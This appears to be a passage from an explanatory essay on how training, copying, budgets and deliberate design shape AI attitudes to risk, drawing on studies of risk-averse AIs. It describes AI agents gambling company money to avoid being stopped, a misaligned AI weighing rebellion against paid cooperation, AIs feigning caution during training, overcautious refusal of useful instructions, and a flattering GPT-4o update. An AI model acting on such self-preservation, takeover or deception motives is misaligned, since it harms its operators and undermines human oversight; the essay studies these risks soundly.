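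This weakens the protection that comes from using several firms' models. However, the 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and better models get fewer wrong. It is not a correlation between outcomes, so it can't simply go into the table above. Some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. If a test's answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on right answers that are marked wrong. To estimate shared risk, researchers would need to know how often failures serious enough to lose customers affect many instances in the same period.

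### Training adds rewards, copying multiplies them

Selection also happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The blog post *Physics of RL* models this process mathematically and compares its equations to those biologists use for competing types.

The comparison hides a difference that matters for risk. Let p be the probability that a model follows the risky policy on a given attempt. In the simplest version of such training, each step changes the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to

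R_risky − R_safe,

where R is the reward. When copies multiply, the logarithm of the ratio between the two types changes by

ln W_risky − ln W_safe,

where W is the growth factor. Suppose the numbers in the example are rewards in one case and growth factors in the other, and that all attempts or copies share the same luck.

| | Change after a good draw (60%) | Change after a bad draw (40%) | Average change |
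|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | +0.69 | −2.01 | −0.39 |
| Training | +1.50 | −1.30 | +0.38 |

Copying drives the risky policy out, while training in small steps makes it more common. Training usually averages over many separate attempts, which favours the policy with the higher arithmetic mean reward. The table shows that training would favour that policy even if every attempt in a batch succeeded or failed together, because rewards add up from step to step. In this respect training resembles Robatto and Szentes's population in continuous time.

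This too is an inference from the equations, and it holds only for simple forms of training. Developers often rescale or cap rewards, which can change how the policies rank. They can also make a policy more cautious by penalising bad outcomes more heavily. If the bad outcome earned less than −0.75 instead of 0.2, training would favour the safe policy.

A habit learned on some tasks can spread to others. *Physics of RL* examines when an AI will start to reason about how to earn reward, instead of learning which actions earn it in each task. In the post's model, this habit tends to win if it improves average performance and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. When the tasks are more varied, the habit can start out rarer and still take over. The post treats the details as a toy, since the model assumes, among other things, that getting better at a task by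 reasoning about reward does not improve the AI's task-specific skills, or the reverse.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks.

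An attitude to risk could be one of those strategies. If gambling raises the average reward in most training tasks, a general willingness to gamble might spread and then affect decisions in which all copies win or lose together. Van der Weij and colleagues do not make this prediction, but their method could test it with risk-taking as the trait.

### When a whole model disappears

Developers can withdraw a model for behaviour that training rewarded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering, although small-scale tests with users had looked favourable. Those tests averaged results over many separate conversations, whereas the withdrawal removed the update for everybody.

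Suppose a bolder policy raises a model's growth factor from 1.5 to 1.8 per quarter but sometimes leads to a withdrawal that leaves only a fifth of the instances. If withdrawals affected instances independently, the bolder policy would grow faster as long as the risk was below 19 per cent per quarter. If one withdrawal affects all the instances together, the risk must be below about 8 per cent. If a withdrawal removes every copy and no successor inherits the policy, the bolder policy does worse in the long run at any constant risk above zero.

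The unit of selection affects how much caution we should expect. Withdrawing a model may end the use of one set of weights, but the developer carries most of its behaviour over into the next model. Firms can also anticipate withdrawals and penalise risky behaviour before release. This is closer to the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe than to selection by repeated disaster.

### Agents that must not run out of money

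An AI can also become cautious or reckless without any selection between copies, if it has a limited budget and stops running when the budget is gone. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this with a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. The survival version ends if the agent runs out of resources.

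Suppose an agent has $10 and 20 tasks left. On the first task it can take $1 for certain or gamble on an even chance of gaining $15 or losing $10, and every later task earns $1. Taking the certain $1 earns it $20 in all. Gambling earns it $34 half of the time, but otherwise it loses its $10 and never reaches the other tasks, so the gamble averages $12 and the agent should take the $1. A company that can immediately replace a bankrupt agent loses no later tasks, so it averages $21.50 from the gamble and should prefer it.

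An agent's incentive to keep running can also favour gambles that are bad for the company. Suppose the agent will stop tonight unless it earns $5, and the safe task pays only $2. Its only chance to keep running is a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of earning $5 and a 70 per cent chance of losing $20 of the company's money, which loses the company $12.50 on average. Hungry juncos have the same incentive to gamble under the energy budget rule, although they risk their own food rather than someone else's.

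Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive and test conditions under which such conflicts arise between an agent and the person it works for, and propose ways to reduce both kinds of distortion. A budget for each agent also doesn't distinguish separate losses from shared ones. That difference matters most to a company running thousands of copies, because it can absorb their separate losses but not a loss that hits them all. The company would therefore need a separate limit on the risks its agents share. This conclusion follows from the population models, not the bandit results.

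### Training caution deliberately

Developers can train AIs to have a particular attitude to risk instead of leaving it to selection or budgets. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that companies should try to make AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They are concerned about an AI whose goals differ from its developers' and which might try to seize control. If that AI valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50 per cent chance of success, it would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate in return for very little.

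They recommend a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments, and α sets its caution. However rich the AI is, its utility never exceeds 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to a given gamble in dollars does not depend on its wealth. Its relative risk aversion is αw, so with α = 0.01 it is 1 at a wealth of $100, as with logarithmic utility, and 10 at $1,000.

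Suppose this AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing, while people have a 51 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. Even unlimited wealth has a utility of 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating is worth more if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x to be about $394. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is a wage of about ten cents a day. If the AI had 90 per cent confidence in the promise, $81 would be enough. But no payment works if it thinks rebellion more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be in that position, and hope that deals with earlier, weaker AIs would help to make the later ones safe.

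An AI that is too cautious may steal small sums. With α = 0.01, an AI would rather cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With α = 1, it would value the two sums almost equally, so it would steal because theft is more likely to succeed. A much less cautious AI, with α = 0.000001, would be almost risk-neutral about $1,000, but about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling under the same odds.

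A cautious AI might also refuse useful instructions because they slightly raise the risk of an outcome it considers catastrophic. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI could use its payment to make the catastrophe less severe. It will tolerate a doubling of the risk if it expects to receive and use its payment in 50 per cent of catastrophes, and a tenfold increase if it expects to do so in 90 per cent. They concede that some instructions could raise a very small risk a thousandfold, and advise against combining this kind of caution with a goal of maximising welfare without limits.

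### One cautious agent or a thousand

The cost of such deals depends on whether instances care about payments to other instances with the same weights. If a million instances cared about those payments as much as their own, paying one instance ten cents a day would satisfy them all. If each cared only about its own payment, satisfying them all would cost $100,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every instance, since the total would still be small compared with the value of the instances' work.

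Copies raise a further objection. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a favourable gamble once but accept it if they could repeat it often, because independent wins and losses average out. A thousand copies might reason in the same way and all agree to gamble. Thornley and MacAskill reply that agents with constant absolute risk aversion do not change their minds in this way. Suppose each of 100 copies can take an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. For one copy with α = 0.01, the average of e^(−αX), where X is the gain, is

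½(e^(−2) + e^1) ≈ 1.43.

Refusing gives 1, and lower is better, so the copy refuses. For independent gambles these averages multiply, so the figure for all 100 is 1.43^100, which is far worse. The copies would therefore also refuse as a group, even though they could expect to win $5,000 in total, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Thornley and MacAskill consider such preferences unwise but consistent, and see no obvious reason for an AI to abandon them.

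The argument assumes independent gambles. If the copies share one outcome, their attitude to risk depends on whether they care about one another's resources. Suppose each of 1,000 copies is offered an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. A copy that cares only about its own money accepts, whether or not the others share its outcome. If all the copies care about their total, they value 1,000 independent gambles at about $489, close to the average gain of $500. If the gambles shared one outcome, the copies would consider them as bad as a certain loss of $931 and refuse.

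Copies that care about their total would therefore be almost neutral towards small individual risks and very cautious about shared ones, even with no history of selection. This conclusion, which Thornley and MacAskill do not draw, suggests that researchers should test an AI's attitude to shared gambles separately, because they could not tell from training on one instance's gambles which of the two attitudes it had learned.

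### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can offer an AI real gambles over small sums but not a real chance to take over the world, so it matters whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it choices between a safe "Cooperate" option and a "Rebel" option with a lower chance of an astronomically large prize.

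| Method | Share of astronomical-stakes choices that were "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The first row also shows the model's original attitude to risk. Given the sums and probabilities, the untrained model nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, as a risk-neutral person would. This may reflect practice at mathematics problems more than a settled attitude, and the model might act differently in a situation that did not look like an exercise.

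The trained models' caution extended at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. But even with the best methods, the model still chose "Rebel" in about three cases out of ten, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The tested models are also much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and they answered questions about gambles instead of acting on real opportunities.

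The 70 per cent is a share of situations, so we cannot infer from it how many copies would rebel at once. If each of ten copies had an independent 30 per cent chance of rebelling, all ten would cooperate only about 3 per cent of the time, but a rebellion by all ten would be extremely rare. If all ten always chose alike, they would all cooperate 70 per cent of the time and all rebel 30 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of the same situation could show which is closer to the truth.

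A capable AI with hidden ambitions might also act cautiously during training and gamble later. Thornley and MacAskill take this possibility seriously, but think that training for caution gives an AI less reason to develop such ambitions than training for exact obedience does. An AI with the wrong goals can still pass training without faking caution, as long as it is cautious about the resources it needs for those goals.

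This caution could also be hard to preserve if AIs competed for wealth. With α = 0.01, an AI refuses any 50–50 bet that could lose it more than $69, however large the possible gain and however rich it is. If it had $1 million, it would turn down a 50–50 bet to win $1,000 or lose $100, which an investor with logarithmic utility would accept. Thornley and MacAskill consider this reluctance an advantage because it would keep a misaligned AI from gaining power through investment. But if AIs could spend their earnings on running more copies of themselves, bolder investors would multiply faster, and cautious ones would remain common only if people kept deciding how many copies of each to run.
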